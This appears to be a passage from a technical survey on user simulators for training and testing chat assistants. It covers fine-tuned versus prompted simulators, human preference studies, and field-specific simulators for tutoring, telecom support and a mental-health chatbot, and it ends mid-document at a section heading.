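The gap between the two American groups was statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the group with the lower figure had only 22 participants. The researchers recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so they can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between countries were not significant.

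The assistant's average success rate with the simulator was 50% by design, because the researchers chose three tasks at each of six levels, from those the assistant never solved in five simulated attempts to those it always solved. The rate with speakers of Standard American English was almost the same, but the ECE of 11.7 shows that the simulator did not accurately predict which tasks they would find hard. With American participants overall, the assistant solved 30.8% of the tasks that it had never solved with the simulator.

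Some of this error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. Five failures in a row on a task may be bad luck, in which case a new attempt would tend to go better even with the same simulator. The ECE would therefore be above zero even if the researchers compared the simulator with itself. This affects every group, so it can't easily explain why the error was much larger for some groups than others.

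The choice of simulator matters about as much as some of these group differences. Across all 115 retail tasks, the assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study also confirms that simulated customers are too polite. Polite words appeared in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% of people's messages.

Asking GPT-4o to be less polite reduced the ECE by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a name and city from a particular country reduced the ECE by 7.9 points for India, barely changed it for Nigeria and raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. Seshadri and colleagues tested no specialised simulator, so it remains unknown whether training one on real users' messages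 would represent these groups more evenly or mostly reproduce the habits of whoever wrote the most training data.

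## Training assistants against simulated users and testing them on people

Researchers can judge a simulator by the assistant it trains instead of by how closely it resembles people. In May 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained copies of the same assistant with different simulators and asked people which assistant they preferred.

People preferred the assistant trained with SFTUser, a simulator fine-tuned on human messages, to the same assistant before training. Training with a plain prompted simulator made no detectable difference. This is the most direct evidence so far that such fine-tuning makes a simulator more useful for training assistants. However, the people in the study did not try the assistants trained with the better prompted simulators, and later experiments give conflicting estimates of the advantage.

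### The user as a training environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever responds to the learner's actions. For a chatbot, that is mainly the user. Write $z$ for the user's intent and $h_t$ for the conversation up to the user's latest message. The assistant $\pi$ writes a reply $a_t$, and the simulator $U$ writes the next message:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad u_{t+1} \sim U(\cdot \mid z, h_t, a_t).$$

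Training adjusts the assistant $\pi$ to raise the expected score of the conversation, while the simulated user $U$ stays fixed. Suppose the assistant asks who a blog post is for. If the simulated user always gives a full answer, the assistant learns to ask such questions. If the simulated user types "idk just write it", the assistant learns to ask less and guess better. The right behavior depends on how real users respond, so training with an unrealistic simulator can teach the assistant the wrong one.

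The idea has a precedent in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where agents trained with a model of human play learned to coordinate with actual people.

### Four simulated users and one training procedure

The Berkeley team compared four simulators, all built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open assistant model.

| Simulator | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompted | Written by the simulator | Prompted with one standard persona |
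| Prompted, real opening | Taken from WildChat | The same prompt |
| Prompted, with personas | Taken from WildChat | A persona drawn at random for each conversation |
| SFTUser | Taken from WildChat | Fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages |

The standard persona is a user who makes little effort, is vague at first and sometimes makes mistakes. The other personas include an impatient user, one who asks for things the assistant can't do, and a careless typist who misspells about one word in five.

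SFTUser follows the recipe of UserLM-8b. The researchers trained it on 268,636 English conversations, which lowered its perplexity on other users' messages from 7.4 to 4.2. It sometimes repeated its previous message, so they regenerated those repeats with more random sampling.

The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the team repeated the WildBench experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. For each task, the assistant held five conversations of up to five turns. Two judge models scored its helpfulness from 0 to 10, based on how well it addressed the user's intent and how useful and clear it was. These scores were the reward, and training compared them across the five conversations for each task. One run involved about 100,000 simulated conversations and took around three days on eight GPUs.

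All five conversations in a group used the same persona. Otherwise, a conversation with the impatient user would have scored lower than one with the standard user, even if the assistant's replies were just as good, and training would have discouraged those replies.

### What 283 people preferred

The researchers recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each person chose a topic and answered a few questions, such as who the readers would be, so that they had something definite in mind. They then wrote to two anonymous assistants at once for at least five turns. After each turn, they chose the better reply and explained their choice, and the conversation continued from that reply.

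With $W$ wins and $T$ ties in $n$ comparisons, the win rate is

$$\frac{W + 0.5\,T}{n},$$

so an assistant with 50 wins, 16 ties and 34 losses scores 58%. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with SFTUser, against the initial assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with SFTUser, against trained with the plain prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
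| Trained with the plain prompted simulator, against the initial assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

People often described the SFTUser-trained assistant as more personal and better at following the conversation, though some found its responses too long or too literary when they wanted something brief. They liked the thorough, polished drafts from the assistant trained with the plain prompted simulator, but often called them stiff and full of bullet points.

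The improvement is moderate, since people still preferred the initial assistant's reply about two times in five. The comparison also couldn't test how well either assistant carries out a plan over a whole conversation, because both replied to the same history, which included the other's replies. Having each person work with one assistant throughout would better test the skills that multi-turn training is supposed to teach.

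A bigger problem is that people tried only one assistant trained against a prompted simulator, the plain version. That simulator isn't fine-tuned on human messages, and it also writes its own opening message, whereas SFTUser's conversations start with a real one. Some of the lead that SFTUser's assistant had among people may therefore come from the real openings.

### The same comparison on WildBench

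The team tested all four simulators on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult requests taken from WildChat. Each request has a checklist of about ten requirements, such as the right number of paragraphs in an essay. The assistant writes one reply, and three judge models from different companies decide by majority vote which requirements the reply meets. The table gives the results for the 1.5B assistant.

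| Training | Requirements met | Win rate of the SFTUser-trained assistant against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 67.0% |
| Plain prompted | 36.1% | 62.2% |
| Prompted, real opening | 37.8% | 59.3% |
| Prompted, with personas | 39.1% | 56.8% |
| SFTUser | 42.9% | – |

Better prompting helped a good deal. The simulator with real openings and personas produced about 60% of the improvement that SFTUser did:

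$$\frac{39.1 - 33.5}{42.9 - 33.5} \approx 0.60.$$

For the 3B assistant, the share was 63%. SFTUser also kept its lead over the prompted simulator with real openings. This is the fairest comparison because both start from the same human messages.

These results suggest how the human study might have gone with a stronger prompted simulator. SFTUser's win rate was 12.2 points above 50% against the plain version and 6.8 points above 50% against the one with personas. If its lead among people shrank in the same proportion, its win rate in the human study would fall from 57.3% to about 54%, which a study of this size could barely distinguish from 50%.

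The gains also depended on the kind of task. The researchers sorted the checklist requirements by what each one tested and found that training with SFTUser did not improve numerical accuracy or code correctness. This is unsurprising, because a simulated user can teach a small assistant model what people ask for and how they react, but not how to do arithmetic.

**Training without a simulator.** The Berkeley team also trained an assistant to write the next reply at many points in real WildChat conversations, using the same judges. On WildBench, this assistant beat every assistant trained with a prompted simulator, winning 57% to 63% of comparisons, and tied with the SFTUser-trained one at 49.3%. WildBench suits this training method because it also tests single replies to real conversations. In whole conversations with five different simulators, the SFTUser-trained assistant scored higher each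 time, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

Much of SFTUser's benefit may therefore come from exposing the assistant to real people's messages, which a developer can also do without a simulator. The 283 participants didn't try the assistant trained on real messages without a simulator, so it is unclear whether people would notice the extra benefit of simulated conversations.

### Larger simulators

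The researchers then varied the size of the simulator and trained the 3B assistant with each one. For the prompted simulators, they used the version with personas.

| Simulator | Requirements met on WildBench |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.1% |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-14B | 57.7% |
| Prompted Qwen3-14B | 57.5% |
| Prompted Qwen3-32B | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B (SFTUser) | 61.5% |
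| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B | 64.8% |

The Berkeley team concludes that making a simulator larger produces better assistants only if the simulator is fine-tuned. The team suggests that a stronger assistant model writes more fluently but no more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model can learn more of the variety in how people write. The perplexity results on real users' messages are consistent with this explanation: 4.85 for the fine-tuned 7B model and 4.01 for the 32B one.

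The contrast is less sharp in the detailed results. Increasing the size of the fine-tuned simulator from 7B to 14B made no significant difference (a 51.9% win rate), so almost all the improvement comes from the 32B model. The assistant trained with a 32B simulator beat the one trained with a 14B simulator 56.8% of the time when the simulators were fine-tuned, and 53.3% of the time when they were prompted Qwen3 models. The gain with prompted simulators is small, but with a margin of error of 2.7 points, the interval just excludes an even split.

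Size therefore seems to help both kinds of simulator, and fine-tuned ones about twice as much as prompted ones. More usefully for developers, the assistant trained with the 14B SFTUser won 57.4% of comparisons against one trained with a prompted model more than twice the SFTUser's size.

### Changing the simulated user

An assistant can score well by learning the habits of the simulator it trained with. To check for this, the team tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. One of these was SFTUser2, fine-tuned on 224,501 later WildChat conversations that were not in SFTUser's training data. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100, with a row for each simulator used for testing and a column for each version of the assistant.

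| Tested with | Initial | Plain prompted | Prompted, real opening | Prompted, with personas | SFTUser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Prompted, with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| SFTUser | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| SFTUser2 | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

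Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because some simulated users are harder to satisfy than others. Subtracting the initial assistant's score in the same row gives a fair comparison. Training with the plain prompted simulator raised the score by 20.0 points when that simulator played the user, but by only 11.9 when SFTUser2 did. Training with SFTUser raised it by 20.2 points with the prompted simulator as the user and by 21.7 with SFTUser2.

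The assistant trained with the plain prompted simulator lost about two-fifths of its gain with a less cooperative user, so some of what it had learned was specific to that simulator. The SFTUser-trained assistant scored highest in every row, even with a prompted simulator that another assistant had trained with.

The problem also grew as conversations went on. When SFTUser played the user, scores fell in later turns for both assistants, but they fell faster for the one trained with the real-opening prompted simulator than for the one trained with SFTUser. When a prompted model played the user, scores stayed roughly flat. A developer who tests an assistant only with the prompted simulator that trained it would miss this weakness.

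But even a test with an unfamiliar simulator can be too optimistic. With SFTUser2 as the user, the judges rated the assistant trained with the plain prompted simulator almost 12 points higher than the initial assistant, yet people preferred the two equally. The participants did only writing tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement, and the rest may come from the judges. All the trained assistants learned to score well with judges that followed a rubric. The team used different judge models for testing, but these may share preferences with the training judges that people don't have. SFTUser2 is also not fully independent of SFTUser, since both learned from users of the same chatbot service.

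### Can a prompted simulator train a good assistant?

An earlier experiment with people was more encouraging for prompted simulators. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o mini playing the user. In a study of 201 people writing documents, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

The Berkeley team borrowed its prompt, its judging rubric and much of its human study from this work, so the different outcome probably has more to do with the assistant or the reward. To score a reply, Wu and colleagues simulated how the conversation might continue after it. They then scored each whole conversation $t$ for a user with goal $g$:

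$$R(t, g) = \text{task success} + \text{engagement} - \min(\lambda \times \text{length}, 1).$$

Task success could mean solving a maths problem correctly or writing a document similar to a target. A judge model scored engagement, and the last term penalised conversations that made people read and write a lot. The Berkeley reward measured only helpfulness, as judged by a model, so it didn't directly reward finishing the task or discourage long replies.

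The two studies together suggest that a prompted simulator can help when the reward captures more of what people want. They don't show whether it would work as well as SFTUser under that reward, because the *CollabLLM* experiments included no fine-tuned simulator.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) repeated the Berkeley experiment more closely in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* and found a much smaller advantage for fine-tuning. They trained the same 1.5B assistant with simulators built on Google's Gemma 3 4B and tested it on WildBench. In both studies, the simulated conversations started with a real user's message.

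| Requirements met | Before training | Prompted simulator | Fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley team, 14B simulators | 33.5% | 37.8% | 42.9% |
| Naous and colleagues, 4B simulators | 28.8% | 39.8% | 40.6% |

The studies used different judges, so the size of each improvement is more informative than the raw scores. Gains from fine-tuned simulators were fairly similar, at 9.4 points in the Berkeley study and 11.8 in the study by Naous and colleagues. Gains from prompted simulators differed far more, at 4.3 and 11.0 points. Naous and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the Berkeley ones, and fine-tuned simulators did produce the larger gain in both studies. But their gap of 0.8 points is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated tests of the same trained assistant, and training it again might change the score by more.

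It isn't clear why the prompted simulator did so much better. The simulators were smaller and came from a different family of models, and the reward averaged a judge's rating of each turn. Naous and colleagues also removed WildBench's conversations from their simulators' training data, a step that the Berkeley team's published list of filters doesn't include. This difference is unlikely to explain much, because WildBench draws on only about 2,000 of the hundreds of thousands of conversations in WildChat.

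### Simulated users that grade the assistant

The main purpose of that second study was to have the simulator supply the reward itself. Before each message, the simulator privately writes what the user thinks of the last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. Chat logs from real users don't include these thoughts, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them for 238,636 points in WildChat conversations, then fine-tuned the simulators on them.

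Using these ratings as the reward produced an assistant that met 41.4% of the requirements, compared with 41.1% when a separate judge rated the same simulator's conversations. The difference is too small to matter, but training without the judge used less than half as much compute. The 4B simulator's average ratings also correlated better with people's ratings of 909 conversations (0.38) than a prompted simulator's did (0.24). That correlation is still low for a reward, and an assistant that learns to exploit such a simulator would be training with an unrealistic user and receiving inflated ratings.

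### How far the result extends

The Berkeley experiments used only small, open models. The simulators ranked in the same order with both assistant sizes, but a 3B assistant has many basic faults that almost any realistic practice might fix. A leading assistant has already had extensive training on human preferences and might gain less from training with SFTUser, or gain something different.

The researchers chose writing tasks for the human study because most people can do them and they reveal little private information. WildBench covers a wider range of requests, but it comes from WildChat, as does SFTUser's training data. An assistant trained with SFTUser may do well on WildBench partly because it was trained with simulations of the same sort of people. The human study addresses this concern well for writing, since its participants and topics didn't come from WildChat, but there is no similar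 evidence for coding, maths or customer service. The researchers doubt that SFTUser would work well on τ-bench, where a simulated customer has to follow long, detailed instructions.

SFTUser learned how people respond to older OpenAI models, so it may react unrealistically as training makes the assistant's replies less like theirs. Starting each simulation from a real message and stopping after five turns limits this problem. The researchers also suggest starting simulations partway through real conversations, or periodically collecting new human conversations with the improved assistant and retraining the simulator on them.

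The largest prompted simulator in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and no leading closed model played the user. In October 2026, Phan and colleagues addressed this by training one agent with prompted GPT-5.5 as the user and another with their own fine-tuned simulator, MIMESIS-9B. They then tested both agents with nine other simulated users on eight kinds of interactive task. The agent trained with MIMESIS-9B did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. It led by 4.3 points when GPT-5.6 played the user, even though the other agent had trained with a model from the same family.

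This makes it less likely that the Berkeley result was due only to weak prompted simulators. But besides training MIMESIS-9B to imitate people's messages, its developers trained it on users' own reports of what they were thinking and rewarded it for 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as changing the requirements partway through or refusing to answer a question. The agent may have benefited because the simulator was more difficult, rather than more realistic. Prompting GPT-5.5 to behave in the same 13 ways would help separate these explanations, and so would a test with people, since all nine users in this experiment were language models.

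Training a useful assistant also doesn't require a simulator that follows instructions well. In tests by Gul and colleagues, only 14.1% of SFTUser's conversations were valid, meaning they ended properly, avoided basic errors, covered at least 80% of the intent and sounded human to at least one of three discriminators. That low rate still makes SFTUser a poor choice for testing whether an assistant can complete a specific task.

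The Berkeley team also looked for a cheaper way to judge a simulator than training an assistant and recruiting people to test it. Simulators whose messages were closer to real ones in meaning and length, and which ended conversations at the right time, tended to produce better assistants. Matching people's capitalisation or average word length had no clear relationship with the assistant's quality. The team compared only a handful of simulators, so these results can help a developer choose which measures to try first, but the developer would still need to test the trained assistant.

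## Simulators built for one field: tutoring, customer service and support chat

UserLM-8b and HumanLM did badly as customers on τ-bench partly because nobody had trained them to play customers. A company that runs a tutoring service or a help desk could train a simulator on its own transcripts. Three research teams did this for maths students, telecom customers and users of a mental-health chatbot. All three simulators sounded more like real users than prompted models did. There is less evidence that they make the same mistakes as real users or expose the same failures in an assistant. None of the teams tested a simulator trained on general chat, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from field-specific data.

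### Students in maths tutoring

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses about 2,000 online chats between British school students and human tutors on Eedi, a maths learning platform. Each chat is about one multiple-choice problem. The team trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1,147 chats and tested them on 382 others. The students wrote three words or fewer in 62% of their messages.

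At each point in a test chat, a model wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with the real one. The prompted models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. One prompt gave only instructions, one added a personality profile, one added a similar chat as an example, and one described the measures and had the model reason first. For the prompted models, the table gives the best score from these four prompts on each measure. All scores are multiplied by 100.

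| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning, 8B | With preference training | Best of four prompts | Prompt with a summary of the real chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of move, such as answering or asking | 66.7 | 68.4 | 57.6 | 51.0 |
| Right or wrong when the student was | 56.7 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 67.6 |
| Same error, when the student made one | 6.6 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 18.7 |
| Similar change in estimated knowledge | 87.7 | 87.9 | 84.0 | 80.6 |
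| Similar meaning | 73.8 | 73.9 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Similar wording | 32.1 | 32.1 | 21.7 | 21.1 |
| How well it predicts the tutor's real reply | 20.4 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |

For the last column, GPT-4.1 received a summary of how the student behaved in the chat it was simulating. The fine-tuned models, even the 3B model trained for 12 minutes on one graphics processor, still beat it on five of the seven measures.

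A summary can show a model what a student will get wrong, but it doesn't teach the model to type like one. When one tutor asked whether the student was happy to enter an answer, the student wrote "yes". The fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you", and the prompted reasoning model wrote a punctuated sentence that included the answer. Students' messages averaged 4.1 words, while those from GPT-4.1, when given an example chat, averaged 10.9.

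The fine-tuned model with preference training instead wrote messages that were too short, averaging 2.3 words, and rarely asked questions. The researchers had the models pick the most likely word at every step, which favours short, common replies. More random sampling produced longer and more varied messages, but they matched real students' messages less well. All the models also wrote in much the same way for every student, whether chatty, terse or discouraged.

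Preference training used the average of the seven measures to decide which messages were better, so its small gains could have been reward hacking. As a check, three people with experience teaching maths rated messages from 38 chats. They found that the preference-trained model made the same kind of move as the student 79% of the time, compared with 61% for the plain prompt and 65% for the prompt with a summary.

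### Why students' errors are hard to imitate

The prompted models' lead on correctness is misleading because most of the students' answers were right, and a model that nearly always answers correctly will usually match them. The error measure covers only the messages in which the real student was wrong, and a simulator scores only by making the same mistake. If a simulator answered wrongly in 30% of those cases and a quarter of its wrong answers matched the student's, it would score 7.5%, close to the fine-tuned models' scores.

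A short chat often doesn't reveal what a student misunderstands until the student makes the mistake. Preference training couldn't solve this because the fine-tuned model's candidate messages seldom included the right error, which left few good examples to reinforce.

Information about a student's past helps a model simulate that student. For a follow-up study, *Who Am I?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,775 chats and 66,705 answers to practice questions from 670 students. One model summarised a student's last eight questions and three chats as a profile, and another used the profile to write the student's messages. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward profiles that made the student's real messages more probable. They also trained the simulator to prefer the real message over messages written for a student with a different level of skill.

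On students who were not in the training data, this system reproduced 14.9% of errors. Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary fine-tuning and no student history reproduced 10.2%, about the same as the 10.5% for the newer GPT-5.4, which had the history and its best prompt. The fine-tuned Llama was still clearly better than GPT-5.4 at making the same kind of move as the student (58.6% against 49.5%).

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained a separate 4B simulator for each of 60 learners of chess, English writing or maths. One person's records are too few to train a model from scratch, so they first trained on records from 100 or 200 other learners in the same subject, then continued training on the individual's own.

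| | Chess | English writing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records per learner | 1,000 | 73 | 153 |
| Match with the learner: StudentSim | 51.5 | 56.2 | 63.8 |
| Match with the learner: GPT-5.4, prompted | 23.2 | 51.4 | 61.2 |
| Corrected after guidance: StudentSim | 90.7 | 64.2 | 91.8 |
| Corrected after guidance: GPT-5.4, prompted | 71.9 | 59.5 | 71.0 |

The lead in matching maths students is about 26 answers out of 990. The chess lead is large, but Maia2, an older program that predicts human moves from a player's rating alone, scored 45.4. Most of the chess lead therefore comes from learning how people play in general rather than how a particular player does.

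The guidance scores measure how often the simulated learner reaches the correct answer after an explanation, whether or not the real learner would have, so they don't measure realism. A simulated student who understood every explanation immediately would score 100.

Yang and colleagues also used their simulator to train a chess tutor, before specialising it to individuals. Chess players found no misleading errors in 90.5% of the tutor's explanations, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and 75.7% for the tutor before this training. But the reward for the StudentSim tutor included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for teaching style, while the reward for the GPT-5.4 version had neither. These additions could explain much of the gain in accuracy. Ratings of how well the explanations taught differed less, at 3.31 against 3.08 out of 5.

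### Customers of a telecom company

In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) tested whether much smaller models could be enough. At Orange, a French telecom company, they trained six models of 135 million to about 1 billion parameters on 87,677 technical-support chats between customers and human agents. GPT-4o mini read each chat and wrote a description of both roles, such as a customer whose TV box won't turn on. Each model learned to play both customer and agent, so it could produce a whole conversation by itself.

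Sixteen volunteers from the company compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. The researchers converted 333 votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. On the standard scale, the chance that $A$ beats $B$ depends on the difference between their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

| Source of the conversation | Realism rating | Customer coherence rating |
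|---|---|---|
| Real customers and agents | 1111 | 1056 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 1103 | 1064 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 992 | 944 |
| Gemma-3-270M, fine-tuned | 947 | 897 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 845 | 1036 |

By this formula, the volunteers would judge the fine-tuned Qwen model's conversation more realistic than a real one 49% of the time, and more realistic than GPT-4o mini's 82% of the time. This is impressive for a model with half a billion parameters, but each pair of sources received only about 33 votes, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for real conversations. Some volunteers also did not know technical support well enough to spot an implausible repair. GPT-4o mini is a weak, dated baseline, and the researchers tested no stronger prompted model.

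Size mattered less than the choice of model, since the Qwen model did better than a Llama model twice as large, though the smallest models did worse. The share of distinct phrases in conversations was 0.67 for people, 0.65 for the Qwen model and 0.14 for the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2. The assistant version of Qwen was a better starting point than the pretrained version, which scored only 0.26 for variety after the same fine-tuning. Naous and colleagues found the reverse with Llama models.

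### When tests of realism disagree

Veyret and colleagues also tested the simulators with discriminators, which are classifiers that try to tell simulated text from real text. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The best classifier correctly identified 78% of the Qwen model's single messages and 98% of its whole conversations, though the volunteers could hardly tell those conversations from real ones.

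Small clues that people miss can add up over a conversation. If a classifier were right about each message 78% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over nine messages would be right 97% of the time. The classifier also read the agent's messages, which were written by the same model that played the customer. When GPT-4o mini played the agent and Qwen the customer, the classifier's accuracy rose to 100%. A customer simulator can therefore score worse in a test on whole conversations because the agent is unrealistic.

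Gemma's single messages, by contrast, were the hardest for the classifiers to detect, at 64%, but the volunteers rated its conversations well below Qwen's for realism and coherence. Its messages were varied and looked like things customers write, but they often fit the conversation poorly. The researchers suspect that people give more weight to whether a conversation makes sense, while classifiers pick up statistical differences.

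The LLM judge was the least useful guide to realism. The judge, GPT-4o mini, gave the customers it had simulated 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and real customers 4.52. It may score its own writing higher, and the real chats may have looked less coherent because false names and details had replaced customers' personal data. Giving orderly conversation higher scores is still a problem, because real customers are often disorderly.

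### Training against a discriminator

A company testing an assistant needs simulated users that expose its faults. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) tested such users with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on up to 160,000 sessions with real users who had agreed to research use. The model received the user's profile, summaries of past sessions, recent messages and a summary of the session to be simulated.

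Supervised fine-tuning made the messages far more like real ones overall, but it also made them repetitive. Variety improved between 10,000 and 40,000 training sessions, then fell at 160,000 as the model increasingly favoured common phrases over rare ones. To correct this, the researchers alternated between training a discriminator and training the simulator:

1. The simulator holds conversations with a range of chatbots.
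2. A new discriminator learns to tell these conversations from real ones, and estimates after each user message how likely the conversation is to be real.
3. The researchers find the two messages in each conversation that most reduced this estimate, and the simulator writes eight alternatives to each.
4. Preference training makes the most convincing alternatives likelier and the original messages less likely.

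If $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the conversation is real after message $t$, the message's reward is

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

A message that cuts the estimate from 0.5 to 0.2 gets a reward of −1.39. Training uses only pairs in which the better message has a positive reward and the worse one a negative one. Each round retrains the discriminator so that the simulator can't keep exploiting the same weaknesses. With UserLM-2.0, Gul and colleagues later applied adversarial training to open-ended chat.

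The table shows the effect of up to three rounds. Variety is the share of two-word phrases in a session that are distinct. The last two columns compare the failures of 14 versions of the chatbot in simulated and real conversations. One gives the correlation between failure rates, and the other gives the KL divergence between the distributions of failure types.

| Simulator | Variety | MAUVE | Correlation of failure rates | Divergence in kinds of failure |
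|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.87 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| One round of DIAL | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Two rounds | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Three rounds | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Prompted GPT-4o's messages were about as varied as the final simulator's, but its very low MAUVE score shows that they were unlike those of real users. Supervised fine-tuning alone predicted failures slightly worse than prompting the same Llama model, so the improvement came from the adversarial rounds. The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 14 chatbots. The 95% interval is roughly 0.51 to 0.94 for two rounds of DIAL and 0 to 0.83 for supervised fine-tuning alone.

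Supervised fine-tuning gave better estimates of how often the chatbot failed. Users simulated by prompted models agreed with the chatbot too readily and were almost never hostile, so they exposed far fewer problems. In a separate comparison, the simulator without adversarial training estimated that 2.65%, 2.42% and 1.78% of messages from three chatbots had a fault, compared with 2.71%, 2.32% and 1.54% with real users.

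That comparison also tested whether the simulator could predict the effect of a change to the chatbots. Slingshot had retrained all three to reduce faults, and the simulator predicted that faults would increase in each. With real users, faults increased in two and fell slightly in the third, from 1.54% to 1.42%. The simulator was therefore right about the direction of change for only two of the three models, although Zhu and colleagues describe the trends as consistent for all three.

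GPT-5 identified the faults, and a human reviewer agreed with only 45% of those it flagged. Using the same detector on real and simulated conversations cancels some of this error, unless the detector works differently on simulated users. Human judgments of realism are consistent with the automatic measures but inconclusive. Team members picked the real session from a pair 67% of the time before adversarial training and 55% after three rounds. Each figure is based on 100 pairs, so the drop could be partly chance.

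### Data, gains and transfer

The three main studies used very different amounts of data, and none compared its simulator with the same prompted models.

| | Maths students | Telecom customers | Ash users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conversations | 1,147 | 87,677 | 10,000 to 160,000 |
| Parameters | 3 or 8 billion | 135 million to 1 billion | 70 billion |
| Clearest gain over prompting | Meaning, wording and type of move | Realism to human readers | Similarity to real messages |
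| Weakest result | Reproducing errors | Fooling classifiers over whole conversations | Predicting failures without adversarial training |
| Tested on another service | No | No | Only after retraining |

Simulators seem to learn how users write from relatively little data. Fine-tuning on about a thousand tutoring chats was enough to beat GPT-4.1 on style. The Ash simulator's MAUVE score was 0.94 after training on 10,000 sessions and barely changed with sixteen times as much data. Reproducing a student's mistakes depends more on knowing that student's history, and exposing a chatbot's failures may depend more on how the simulator is trained.

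Nobody has tested the Eedi simulator at another school service or the Orange simulator at another company. Zhu and colleagues applied DIAL to MultiWOZ, but they trained a new simulator on 8,438 of its dialogues. Adversarial training raised that simulator's MAUVE score from 0.14 to 0.39 and nearly doubled the variety of its phrases. This shows that the method can work on another dataset, but not that a simulator of Ash users can simulate someone booking a hotel.

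Other simulators have handled unfamiliar services. *SpokenUS* (2026) describes a 3B simulator for spoken requests that scored 0.90 for covering the user's goal in kinds of service it had not trained on. A general model of the same size scored 0.59, but a general 7B model scored 0.95. *TRACER* (2026) reports that its trained simulator was 8.4 points more accurate than the strongest rival at predicting whether financial customers' problems would be resolved, with no training on such conversations. Its messages were only 0.7 points closer to the real ones. Some of what simulators learn about pursuing a goal therefore carries over to new services, though a larger general model may do the same job without special training.

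Changing the assistant may matter as much as changing the service. The students and telecom customers in the training data were writing to human tutors and agents, but developers would mostly use these simulators to test AI tutors and agents. People may be blunter with an AI or give up sooner. The Ash data avoids this problem because its users were talking to a chatbot.

Companies can also use their transcripts without fine-tuning a model. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian bank, used 4,000 real conversations to set up simulated customers that rely on prompted personas. Across four versions of a card-delivery assistant, scores in simulation correlated strongly with scores from real customers. With only four versions, though, a correlation of 0.9 or stronger would appear by chance about one time in ten. A live trial provides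 stronger evidence. The bank used simulation to choose a new model for its assistant, and in a trial with real customers the share who finished without asking for human help rose by 8.8 percentage points. This shows that a prompted simulator can help a company find a better assistant, but the bank didn't test whether a simulator fine-tuned on the same conversations would have found an even better one.

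## OSim: one model trained on 62 sources of human behaviour

The simulators of maths students, telecom customers and Ash users each learned from one kind of conversation. In June 2026, in a project called OdysSim, Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University instead trained one 8-billion-parameter model, OSim, on 62 public datasets to imitate chatbot users, Reddit commenters, fictional characters, survey respondents and many others.

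OSim scores about as well as the best prompted models on a set of 23 tests. Most of that performance comes from training on the same kinds of test, and the broad data added little once the model had that training. On customer-service tasks, which it wasn't trained on, OSim's reactions to the assistant were close to people's, but it gave a poor estimate of how often the assistant succeeds.

### What the collection contains

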